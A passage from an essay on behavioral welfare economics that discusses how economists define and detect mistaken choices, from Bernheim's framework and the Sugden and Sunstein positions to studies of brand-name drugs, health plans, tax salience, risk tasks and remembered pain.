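They acknowledge that their method has limits. An investor with all her savings in shares will need money more if the market falls, so she may bet on a fall without expecting one. Choices may also reveal that someone made a mistake without revealing which one. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anesthetic, and would commit herself to that in advance, but asks for one during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain,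 but her earlier choice is better if she lost her resolve.

The same problem arises at lunch. Suppose that when the woman orders, she can bet on which dessert she will eat, and she receives a small payment only if she eats it. If she bets on fruit and then always takes cake, she has predicted her own behavior wrongly, but we still don't know which dessert is better for her. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations. If she bets on cake when she is hungry and on fruit when she is full, she is probably mistaking her present appetite for her future one, which economists call projection bias. Weak will wouldn't explain this pattern, because the dessert she wants to commit to eating next week shouldn't depend on how hungry she is now.

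### A circular definition

A common definition of a mistake is a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Economists can't observe those preferences, so they infer them from the person's choices, leaving out the mistaken ones. This is circular. Suppose someone orders fruit on one occasion and takes cake on another. If we leave out the cake, we infer that she prefers fruit, and so taking the cake was a mistake. Leaving out the fruit instead gives the opposite result. Either inferred preference agrees with our decision about which choice to leave out, but gives us no reason for that decision.

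Bernheim avoids the circle by defining mistakes without mentioning true preferences. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would pick a different available option if she understood them. His example is an American in London who knows that traffic comes from the right but looks left before stepping in front of a bus. We can call this a mistake without assuming anything about the pedestrian's goals, because he failed to notice the bus and would have waited if he had noticed it.

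Misunderstanding alone does not make a choice a mistake. The woman who forgot that the yellow box contained pears would have made the right choice by luck if she had liked pears more than apples.

Bernheim also suggests a test for the coin example. First we ask the gambler factual questions to see whether she understands conditional probability. Then we repeat the bets, but rename the sides of the coin before each flip, calling them "cats" and "dogs" for one flip and "Wilma" and "Ferd" for the next, without telling her which is which. The odds haven't changed, but she can no longer think that one side is due. If her choices change, we can rely on the ones she makes with the new names.

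This approach gives the same answer as Kőszegi and Rabin's method, but it also works when nobody knows the true odds. Suppose a student will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she actually passed 90%, and when we remind her of this she will pay up to $80. If we find no other misunderstanding, we can use the $80 valuation instead of the $60 one, even though we don't know her chance of passing and she may value money more when she has something to celebrate. If the ticket costs $70 and she turns it down because of her faulty memory, she loses $10, the difference between the $80 valuation and the price.

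### Wrong beliefs and wrong aims

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, sort the possible objections to a choice. Suppose a person picks an action x from a set X, the action leads to the outcome g(x), and u measures how good she judges that outcome to be. Her problem is to find

the x in X that maximizes u(g(x)).

A critic could say that she misunderstands which actions are available (X), misunderstands what they lead to (g), fails to find the maximum, or has the wrong aims (u). Misunderstanding X or g is a characterization failure, which Bernheim and Taubinsky accept as a reason to disregard a choice, but they don't accept wrong aims as one.

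Failing to find the maximum of u would also be a mistake, but it is hard to detect without knowing u. When we say that the woman took the cake out of weakness of will, which seems to be an example of such a mistake, we assume that her aims at lunch were the same as a week earlier. If they were different, our complaint is really about her aims at lunch.

Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to a person about her aims. Her views about her life should come first because it is hers, and only she has direct access to her experiences. Suppose she knows how each dessert tastes and affects her health. An observer who says that she cares too much about taste is weighing the same experiences differently, and no further evidence could show that his weights are the right ones. The gambler's case is different because the odds of a fair coin don't depend on anyone's values.

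He suspects that economists who treat long-run plans as the true preferences are "successful workaholics" who think everyone should be more like them. He makes an exception for addiction, because there is evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that forecasts rewards, so that cues associated with the drug make the addict expect too much from it. This error, which nobody has shown ordinary cake to cause, is a wrong belief about consequences or something close to one.

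I think this argument shows that an observer can't prove her aims wrong by experiment, but not that her aims are right. The case for deferring to her also depends on the liberal principle that people should run their own lives, which is a value judgment.

The same preference can also be an aim in itself or rest on a belief. If the woman wants cake for its own sake, the evaluator should defer to her. But if she wants to feel well in the afternoon and thinks cake will help, she is making a forecast, which could be wrong. Bernheim accepts that if people ultimately care about their states of mind, every choice of food involves a forecast of this kind. So we have to know what she ultimately wants before we can tell whether evidence could correct her, and we may have to ask her.

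### Is there a rational person inside?

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized what they called preference purification, the attempt to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of error from her choices. They argued that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They asked readers to imagine a cafeteria customer who has no false beliefs and reasons perfectly, but still prefers whichever dessert is at the front of the counter. He has made no error whose removal would reveal a ranking of desserts independent of the display.

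Bernheim and Taubinsky cite studies in which the weather at the time of choosing affected decisions that had no immediate consequences. We have no good reason to say that people reveal their true preferences when it is sunny and make mistakes when it rains, or the reverse.

This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a single consistent ranking remains once we remove the errors. It is less of a problem for the coin example, where the gambler's belief is plainly false. Bernheim can also accept much of the criticism, since he doesn't assume people have such a ranking and P\* doesn't require one.

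But the planner still has to ask what a person would choose if she understood her options, and the answer may depend on how we explain them. This is harder with young children and people with severe cognitive impairments, who may never understand some of their options. For them, Bernheim and Taubinsky propose using the choices of otherwise similar people who do understand. That may be the best we can do, but the planner is then relying on what other people want.

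Adam Oliver, who writes on behavioral public policy, denied in 2024 that inconsistency is an error. His view is plausible for the woman at lunch, who may simply want different things at different times. Bernheim agrees that a reversal alone doesn't prove a mistake.

However, people sometimes regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people in a laboratory which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could revise choices that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, and many did. These revisions are better evidence of error than inconsistency alone because they draw on the person's own standard. But Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that some people may make their answers consistent just to satisfy an experimenter who points out a conflict and asks them to reconsider.

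### Judging by opportunity

Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want when they choose, rather than by their true preferences. Under this criterion, a counter with fruit and cake is better than one with only fruit, whether or not the woman's wants are stable. Nobody has to decide which of her choices were mistakes.

The criterion protects people from planners who are too confident about what is good for others. But it counts an added option as a gain even when it makes someone worse off, as when the kitchen adds cake to the menu of the woman who would be happiest with only fruit. It also works poorly when people misunderstand their options. A shopper who could buy a mislabeled box has one more opportunity, but she may use it only by mistake.

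Some people also want fewer options. If the woman asks the kitchen to refuse any swap on the day, we can say that she is using an opportunity to commit herself or that she is losing an opportunity to change her mind. Sugden gives more weight to her freedom to act on what she wants at each moment. His view is coherent, but someone who wants to be bound by her plans may reject it. According to Bernheim and Taubinsky, opportunity-based approaches have so far had little influence on behavioral public economics.

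### When may a planner overrule someone?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favor nudges, which change how people see their options while leaving the options almost unchanged. They call their position libertarian paternalism because people remain free to choose while a planner tries to improve their choices.

Bernheim shows how we might judge a nudge without relying on the planner's values. Suppose a man who knows little about finance would save nothing for retirement, but would save 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. Neither choice is good evidence of what he values, because he doesn't understand the consequences of saving. An adviser then explains them without recommending anything, and the man decides to save 8%. He also says he would rather save 10% than nothing. The advertisements therefore help him if giving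 everyone an adviser would cost too much. If he had understood the consequences and still chosen to save nothing, we couldn't justify the advertisements this way.

Sunstein would go further and let welfare override some informed choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky explain that such a view depends on what a good life consists of. If it consists of pleasure, or of things such as health that are good whether or not a person wants them, a well-informed person can choose badly. If it consists of getting what she wants, an evaluator can only correct how she pursues her aims.

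Many laws limit choices that people might make with full information, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet or selling themselves into permanent servitude. Anyone who supports these laws for the sake of the people they restrict has some reason to take Sunstein's position seriously. But if a rider knows the risk and prefers to ride without a helmet, we can't infer from her choices that her life would go better with one. A planner who overrules her needs an argument about what makes a life go well, and she may dispute it.

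### Value judgments in the inference

Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev (2026), and a CESifo working paper on "hidden objectivism" from the same year, argue that inferring what someone wants already involves value judgments. If they are right, we can't separate an economist's factual findings about what someone wants from a planner's later decision about whether to respect it.

In the lunch example, the woman's two choices conflict only if we decide that the time of choosing isn't part of the option. To say that hunger distorted her choice, we have to decide that a hungry person is a worse judge of food than a full one. Neither decision follows from her behavior, and someone who thinks that people should live in the moment might decide differently.

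Kőszegi and Rabin concede that their assumptions may involve value judgments, but reply that standard economics relies on such assumptions too. Bernheim and Taubinsky want economists to state openly which choices they exclude, so that others can see how the conclusions change under different exclusions. Stating the exclusions doesn't remove the value judgments behind them. Some of these judgments are more controversial than others. Almost everyone would accept that a gambler values a dollar equally after heads and after tails, but far fewer would accept that the plans we make a week ahead always express what we really want.

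### What a planner could do about dessert

Suppose the woman took the cake because she thought the fruit came from a tin, but would have taken the fruit if she had known it was fresh. Bernheim would disregard her choice of cake, so on his view a colleague ordering for her should order fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin would agree, because she has revealed a false belief about the fruit. A canteen manager who followed Sugden could put up a sign saying the fruit is fresh, but would keep selling cake.

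The positions lead to different conclusions if she knew exactly what both desserts were like. The manager using Kőszegi and Rabin's method would look for the cause of her switch. If she is weak-willed, he could serve her fruit and refuse to let her change the order. If she orders fruit because she is full and can't imagine being hungry, he should serve cake, which she picks when she is hungry.

Under Bernheim's method, the manager couldn't rank fruit against cake. Oliver would see no error for him to correct. Sunstein would let him put fruit at the front of the counter if he had good evidence that it would make the customer's life go better, and in a serious enough case might let him stop selling her cake. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's argument implies that any manager who steers her toward one dessert should admit that he is relying on his own values as well as her choices.

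Sugden's manager would offer both desserts and let her switch until she starts eating. But if she is away and her colleague has to place an order that nobody can change, the opportunity criterion doesn't determine which dessert the colleague should order.

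## How do economists detect mistakes in practice, and how reliable are the methods?

To show that someone chose badly, economists usually compare her choice with another, which may be a better-informed person's choice or her own after she has learned more. A difference between the two is evidence of a mistake only if they would have been the same given the same information. Nobody can observe that directly, so every method has to rely on an assumption about it.

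### Pharmacists and painkillers

In 2013, CVS, an American pharmacy chain, sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets on its website for $6.29 and 100 of its own-brand tablets, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. People who buy Bayer may get something from the brand, such as reassurance, or they may wrongly think it works better.

Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at what experts buy. They combined household purchase records with a survey that asked shoppers to name the active ingredients in headache remedies. The average shopper got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%. Pharmacists chose national brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper.

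Pharmacists also earn more than most people and may shop at different stores, so the researchers compared shoppers with similar incomes who used the same chain in the same market and quarter. Knowledge seems to matter more than status. Nurses knew far more about the ingredients than lawyers did, despite less schooling and lower pay. Among shoppers who named every ingredient and thought store brands were as safe as name brands, education and occupation made little difference to what they bought.

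We can call the other shoppers mistaken only if we assume that a brand does as much for a pharmacist as for anyone else. This could be false. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve a headache better, telling a buyer the truth could make her worse off, as Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that, if the assumption holds, making everyone as informed as a pharmacist or physician would gain consumers the equivalent of 4% of their spending on headache remedies at current prices.

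The method treats only some brand purchases as mistakes. Chefs buy more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people do, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowers the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. When experts also pay extra for a national brand, we have no evidence that other buyers are wrong to do the same.

### Dominated health plans

We don't need an expert to identify a mistake when the chosen option is worse whatever happens. Suppose an employer offers two health plans that cover the same treatment. One costs $2,400 a year and has a deductible of $500, the amount an employee must pay toward her treatment before the insurance starts. The other costs $1,600 and has a deductible of $1,000. An employee who picks the first plan pays $800 more to avoid at most $500 in bills. She ends up $800 worse off than under the second plan if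 she stays healthy and $300 worse off if she gets seriously ill, so neither poor health nor a dislike of risk can justify her choice.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied about 24,000 employees at an American firm whose health plans differed only in premiums and cost sharing. Most employees chose dominated plans, overspending by about 24% of their premiums. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) estimates that the high-deductible plan dominates at roughly half of firms, and that choosing it typically saves more than $500 a year.

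This reasoning assumes that the plans differ only in money and that only the yearly total matters. An employee with no savings might reasonably prefer a higher premium, taken from her pay in small amounts, to a sudden bill. That could explain some of these choices, but the explanation is strained when the extra premium is larger than the bill she avoids.

Economists can also identify a mistake correctly without knowing whether correcting it will help. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones 2024) describes a study by Benjamin Handel of a large firm where many workers stayed in a health plan after it became dominated. They behaved as if switching cost them about $2,000, far more than the time and effort seem to be worth. If premiums stayed fixed, helping them switch would make them better off. But in Handel's model, helping them switch leads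 workers with low medical costs to leave some plans, which raises premiums in those plans and makes workers as a whole worse off.

### Overlooked taxes and running costs

American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) had a grocery store display tax-inclusive prices on 750 products for three weeks. The tax was 7.375%, according to the NBER's summary of the research, *When Taxpayers Ignore Less Visible Taxes*. The amount shoppers owed did not change, but demand for these products fell by 8%.

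Unfamiliar tags might put shoppers off for other reasons, but Chetty and colleagues found a similar difference without changing any tags. When states raise excise taxes on alcohol, which are part of the posted price, people cut their drinking significantly more than when states raise sales taxes.

To measure welfare, Chetty and colleagues assume that shoppers respond correctly to posted prices. Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs $10 to supply, sells for $10 before tax, and is worth $10.30 to a shopper. If the price tag included the 74-cent tax, she wouldn't buy it. If she overlooks the tax, she buys the shampoo and loses 44 cents. But the government collects 74 cents, so together they gain 30 cents. A hidden tax can therefore waste less than a visible one, even though it leads people to make mistakes. Rees-Jones notes that this conclusion may not hold in richer models.

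Economists can use information, like a new price tag, to test whether people are making mistakes. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) used two randomized experiments to test whether shoppers undervalue efficient light bulbs, which cost more to buy but less to run. One experiment compared the same people's choices with and without information about energy costs.

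Some made-up numbers show how such choices lead to a welfare estimate. Suppose 100 shoppers choose between an efficient bulb and an ordinary one that costs $1 less, and that 30 choose the efficient bulb without information and 50 choose it with information. Suppose also that 50 uninformed shoppers would choose the efficient bulb if it were $1 cheaper than the ordinary one. The information then has the same effect as a $2 price cut, so we infer that uninformed shoppers undervalue the efficient bulb by $2.

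The 20 shoppers who switch had been choosing the wrong bulb. Once informed, they value the efficient bulb at between $1 and $3 more than the ordinary one. Since it costs only $1 more, their mistake was costing them between nothing and $2. If their valuations are evenly spread, the total loss is

½ × 20 × $2 = $20.

A $2 subsidy would lead uninformed shoppers to choose as informed ones do, and so recover the $20. The subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to buyers, so it doesn't change the total. A ban on ordinary bulbs would also recover the $20, but it would force the efficient bulb on 50 people who don't want it even when they know the running costs. If their valuations are spread just as evenly, they would lose between nothing and $5 each, or $125 in all.

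Allcott and Taubinsky similarly conclude from their data that moderate subsidies may increase welfare, but that imperfect information and inattention don't by themselves justify a ban on incandescent bulbs. According to J-PAL, a research center that runs and promotes randomized trials, the best subsidy was $3 per bulb, and many participants still preferred incandescent bulbs after getting the information.

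These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the informed choices reflect what shoppers want. If a shopper takes the information as a hint about which bulb the experimenter wants her to buy, we will overstate her earlier mistake. If she still misunderstands something else, such as how long the bulbs last, her informed choice may be wrong too.

### People whom the default doesn't sway

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a method for cases where nobody knows what an informed choice would look like. It relies on people who choose the same thing however the options are presented.

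Suppose 90% of employees join a pension plan when joining is the default, and 50% join when they have to sign up. We randomly assign employees to the two defaults and assume that nobody picks an option just because it isn't the default. Then 50% would join either way, 10% would stay out either way, and the other 40% follow the default. Among those whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 50 out of every 60, or 83%, choose to join.

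If we also assume that employees unswayed by the default choose what they want, between 50% and 90% of all employees want to join. The share is only partially identified because we can't infer what the 40% who follow the default want from their choices. To get a single number, we have to assume something about them, for example that they want the same things as unswayed employees of the same age and income. But they may follow the default because they have less at stake, in which case they could differ from the others in ways we haven't recorded.

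People who choose the same option whatever the default can also be mistaken. An employee may stay out of a savings plan whether or not enrollment is automatic because she doesn't know that her employer would match her contributions.

### Choices that people revise

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, described earlier, people whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed could change the choices, drop the axiom or leave the conflict as it was.

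Suppose someone prefers $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a fifth. We can think of it as the same choice, except that she first faces an 80% chance of getting nothing whichever option she picks. The independence axiom of expected utility theory therefore requires her to choose the same way both times. Many people don't, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

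If she endorses the axiom and revises one of her choices, her revision is evidence of which one she regards as the mistake, so we don't have to decide for her. This assumes that she changed it because she thought again, and not to please the experimenter or because the axiom sounded sensible in the abstract. If she drops the axiom instead, both original choices stand.

### Three tests of the same choices

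*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions to compare three ways of detecting errors. It calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information and objectives as the person, and who optimized perfectly, would choose differently. A choice can be improvable without being a mistake if the person took a shortcut that saved enough effort to be worth taking.

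Economists worry more about false alarms than missed errors when they test for mistakes. Evaluators use these tests to decide which choices to set aside, so a false alarm leads them to discard good evidence of what someone wants. If one test misses an error, another may find it.

The main experiment had 999 American subjects. In a typical task, they chose between $23 for sure and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. Other tasks used different chances, and the sure amount was always $1 above or $1 below the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure amount half the time. Further tasks divided both chances of winning by five to test for the common ratio effect.

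The subjects who described the options before choosing took the sure amount 74% of the time. Such caution over small sums is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a person who maximizes the expected utility of her wealth, and who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Few people are that cautious, so either the theory leaves out something people care about or their choices over small sums contain errors.

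**Tests of understanding.** Before each choice, these subjects filled in a table with the chance of drawing each kind of ticket and the prize it carried. They made errors in 11% of the tables for risky tasks. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when their tables were right and 67% when they were wrong. The common ratio effect was also larger when the tables were right, at 15 percentage points against 8, so on this test neither pattern comes from misunderstanding.

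**Confidence.** Other subjects rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and filled in their tables only after making all their choices. Treating ratings below 50 as a sign of error sets aside 11% of the risky choices. Subjects took the safer option in only 43% of these, compared with 78% of the rest, and the common ratio effect was reversed. This test therefore suggests that people err when they fail to be cautious.

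The same subjects also did riskless matching tasks, choosing between amounts such as $23 and 0.8 × $30. Anyone who wants more money should take the second option, worth $24. Subjects got 24% of these tasks wrong, and their errors looked like risk aversion. They picked the option corresponding to the sure amount in the risky choices 64% of the time, although it was the better one only half the time. They also showed a 14-point counterpart of the common ratio effect. If the same errors explain the risky choices, small-stakes risk aversion is a mistake.

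The tests therefore lead to opposite advice. Suppose an adviser has to choose for someone who usually prefers $23 to an 80% chance of $30. He should take the $23 if he trusts the confidence ratings, but the gamble if he trusts the riskless tasks.

### What tests of understanding miss

We can check the test of understanding on the riskless tasks, where we know the right answer. Subjects with correct tables chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 65% for subjects whose tables had errors. But subjects with correct tables still made a quarter of the wrong choices.

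Some subjects worked out both amounts correctly and still chose the smaller one. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic, so they preferred an amount they could simply read. When only one option needed a calculation, 68% of these puzzling choices were for the option that didn't.

The test probably misses more mistakes in risky tasks, where a person has to do more than compare two numbers. She may describe a gamble perfectly but use a rough rule to decide whether to take it. Adding questions wouldn't fully solve the problem. If we ask everyone for a gamble's average payoff, we will wrongly fail people who don't care about averages. Some things that matter to a choice, such as how disappointed a person expects to be if she loses, are also hard to ask about.

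### What people mean by low confidence

A person who picks an 80% chance of $30 may be certain she made the right choice but still give a low confidence rating because she might win nothing. To find out how common this is, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new subjects why they were less than fully confident. They rated eight reasons after reading an example of each. Four of the reasons, such as not having understood the options, implied doubt about the quality of the decision, while the other four, such as being nearly indifferent, did not.

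In risky tasks, a reason of the first kind ranked top for only 22% of choices, and a reason of the second kind for 87%. (The figures total more than 100% because some choices had ties.) For half the choices, a top reason was that the chosen option was risky, which explains why confidence ratings make gambling look like the error. In riskless tasks, reasons that implied doubt about the decision ranked top for 52% of choices, so the same rating means different things in different tasks.

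Better wording helped only a little. In another experiment, subjects were asked how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and information. Enke and co-authors had used this question in earlier work. Doubt about the decision was now a top reason for 38% of risky choices, while other reasons came top for 81%.

These explanations are self-reports, and subjects may have misjudged their own reasons. But most subjects could sort examples into the right categories, and a single confidence score is also a self-report, open to the same doubt. Asking people directly whether they understood the options may be more promising.

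### The dispute over riskless tasks

The case for riskless tasks comes mainly from the economist Ryan Oprea. In his 2024 study, he described both lotteries and riskless tasks using 100 boxes containing money. In a lottery, a subject received the contents of one box picked at random, while in the riskless version she received the total from all 100 boxes divided by 100. With $30 in 80 boxes and nothing in the other 20, the riskless version paid exactly $24.

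Oprea found the classic patterns of risky choice in the riskless version, and people who showed them in the risky version tended to show them in the riskless one too. No attitude to risk can justify undervaluing a guaranteed $24. He concluded that both sets of choices reflect the difficulty of evaluating the boxes, and that we can learn little about welfare from theories of risk preference built to explain these patterns.

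Bernheim and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of the similarity. The riskless tasks look like lotteries, so some subjects mistake them for lotteries and apply their ordinary attitudes to risk. This produces the same pattern without showing that anything is wrong with their risky choices.

They tested this by making it more obvious that the riskless task involved no risk. In some versions subjects filled in the tables first, and in others they saw a prominent reminder that there was no risk. The table below shows how often subjects chose the sure amount, or its riskless counterpart, and the size of the common ratio effect in percentage points. Without errors, the riskless columns would show 50% and 0. The last two versions follow Oprea in using the same display for risky and riskless tasks, but with bags of tickets instead of boxes.

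| Version | Risky: sure amount | Risky: common ratio effect | Riskless: counterpart | Riskless: common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Reminder, no tables | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Same display for both tasks | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Same display, with reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

Subjects' caution in the risky tasks barely changed, but most of the corresponding behavior in the riskless tasks disappeared. The tables that subjects filled in before each choice support the same conclusion. In them, subjects described 12% of the riskless tasks as if they were risky. They chose the counterpart of the sure amount 71% of the time in those tasks, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks.

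Some of the remaining pattern seems to arise because subjects distrust their own arithmetic. In a further experiment, Bernheim and colleagues varied which option needed a calculation. When the second option was worth more, subjects chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. Avoiding an option because of such doubts may itself be a form of caution, so it doesn't show that caution about real gambles is a mistake.

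Banki, Simonsohn and co-authors had raised a similar objection to Oprea's own data in 2025. The riskless patterns came disproportionately from people who had made mistakes in his comprehension quiz. Oprea replied that careless people take the same shortcuts in every task, so the quiz may simply identify those people. He also pointed out that subjects got feedback and improved as the quiz went on, which suggests they understood the tasks by the time they made their choices.

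The new experiments count against both replies. If the quiz only picked out careless people, those with perfect scores should have looked less cautious in risky tasks too. Instead they were slightly more cautious, although in Oprea's data those who made quiz errors showed somewhat stronger risk-taking patterns. In the main experiment, subjects who made mistakes during training were more likely to misread riskless tasks later, even after feedback.

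Another of Oprea's arguments is harder to answer. If the riskless task is too easy to see through, it may remove the difficulty that causes errors in lotteries. A reminder could then weaken the pattern by making people think harder, not only by correcting a misunderstanding. Bernheim and colleagues reply that people seem to approach the two tasks differently. In one experiment, 82% said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the risky ones. Those who calculated in the riskless tasks showed little of the pattern there, but were as cautious as anyone else with real gambles.

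On balance, the evidence for misreading is strong enough that we can't use the riskless tasks to call small-stakes risk aversion a mistake. It could still be a mistake rather than a genuine preference, because people may rely on crude rules when they face lotteries, and the one test that Bernheim and colleagues don't reject would often fail to detect this.

The implications are less clear for the earlier finding by Enke and co-authors that errors cause most of the hyperbolic pattern in discounting. They also used a matching task, with shrinking payments, and treated doubt as a sign of error. Some subjects may have read "shrunk 6 times" as a delay, and a person can doubt a choice about next year's money because she doesn't know what she will need by then. But Bernheim and colleagues studied only risk, so neither problem has been shown to matter for delay. Researchers could test for the misreading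 by asking subjects when each payment would arrive and checking whether the pattern persists among those who answer correctly.

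## Can reported well-being replace choice as the standard?

The tests in the last section mostly check a person's choice against another choice, made by the same person or a better-informed one. We could instead check it against how the person's life feels. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin 1997) distinguishes two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight a person gives outcomes when she chooses, which economists infer from her behavior. Experienced utility is how good or bad her life feels from moment to moment.

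The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in the second sense, to mean how good or bad people feel, in 1789. Economists later dropped this meaning, partly because of the old objection that feelings can't be measured. They also thought measuring them was unnecessary, because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel best.

To show that choices are not enough, Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so the next morning he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility, and his choices give us no reason to throw away the one that shocks him, but his gasp does. Bernheim could also reject that toaster by asking which one the man would use if he knew about the shock, but somebody would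 first have to notice that it hurt him.

### Adding up moments

Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. To get from a record of such moments to a total for a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Improving any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole.

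Apart from a technical condition on continuity, these assumptions hold exactly when we can rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and gives zero the value zero. The order of the moments makes no difference. A minute of pain counts the same this year as in ten years, so there is no discounting of the future.

We need v because the ratings may show only which moments feel worse, not how much worse. Suppose one treatment causes 10 minutes of pain at level 6 and another causes 30 minutes at level 3. If we add the ratings for each minute, the totals are 60 and 90, so the longer treatment is worse. But if pain at level 6 is more than three times as bad as pain at level 3, the shorter one is worse. Kahneman and colleagues show that we can drop v and add the ratings directly if equal steps on the scale stand for equal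 differences in feeling.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that the third assumption concerns feelings and not activities. A long afternoon walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so the value of one part of the day seems to depend on the rest. But the tired walker will give her walk a lower rating, and that rating already includes the effect of the tennis.

Adding up feelings could settle cases that choices leave open. The unambiguous choice relation P\* doesn't rank fruit against cake for the woman at lunch. We have seen two sets of numbers that fit her choices, one in which fruit is worth more to her in total and one in which cake is. A good enough record of her feelings would rule out at least one of them.

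### What people remember

When people choose, they have no such record to consult. They rely on memory, which seems to depend mostly on an episode's most intense moment and its last one. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an earlier study in which people judged how unpleasant an episode had been for somebody else, using discomfort ratings that he had supposedly given every five minutes. Two of the episodes were:

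| Ratings | Sum | Peak | End | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The second episode contains the first plus five more minutes of discomfort, so its total discomfort is greater. But the average of its peak and final discomfort is lower, and people judged it much less unpleasant. Across all the episodes, the peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration for another 3%.

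In the main experiment, 32 male students each completed two cold-water trials. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell noticeably at the end of the long trial, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

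These choices are hard to defend. On average, the students said that the long trial had caused less overall discomfort, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Most could tell which trial had lasted longer, and nothing they said suggested that they were accepting extra pain for a better memory. In related experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who compared hypothetical versions of the two trials almost always avoided the extra pain. Yet a student who chooses to repeat the long trial every time is consistent, so no test based on GARP would detect the mistake.

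Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

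The effect on later choices is less certain. Over roughly the next five years, 53% of the patients with the longer procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found. The trial also suggests that memory depends on more than the peak and the end. Patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). The correlation with duration was only 0.10.

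Whether doctors should add a little pain to improve a patient's memory of a procedure is disputed. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Adding up feelings doesn't always favor the shorter procedure. The extra minutes count against the longer one, but if a better memory brings a patient back for an examination that prevents a cancer, she may gain years of good feelings.

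### Choosing something other than happiness

The students in the cold-water experiment misjudged their own past, but people can also pass up happiness knowingly. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a worse-paid job that leaves more. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers agreed about 83% of the time.

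Wrong forecasts can't explain the other 17%, because the comparison uses the respondent's own forecast. Someone who expects the second job to make her happier but would take the first must care about something else or expect to act against her own judgment. Benjamin and his co-authors found that other predictions also helped explain the choices, including predictions about people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status. The choices were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more high-minded, or more practical, than they would be with a real job offer.

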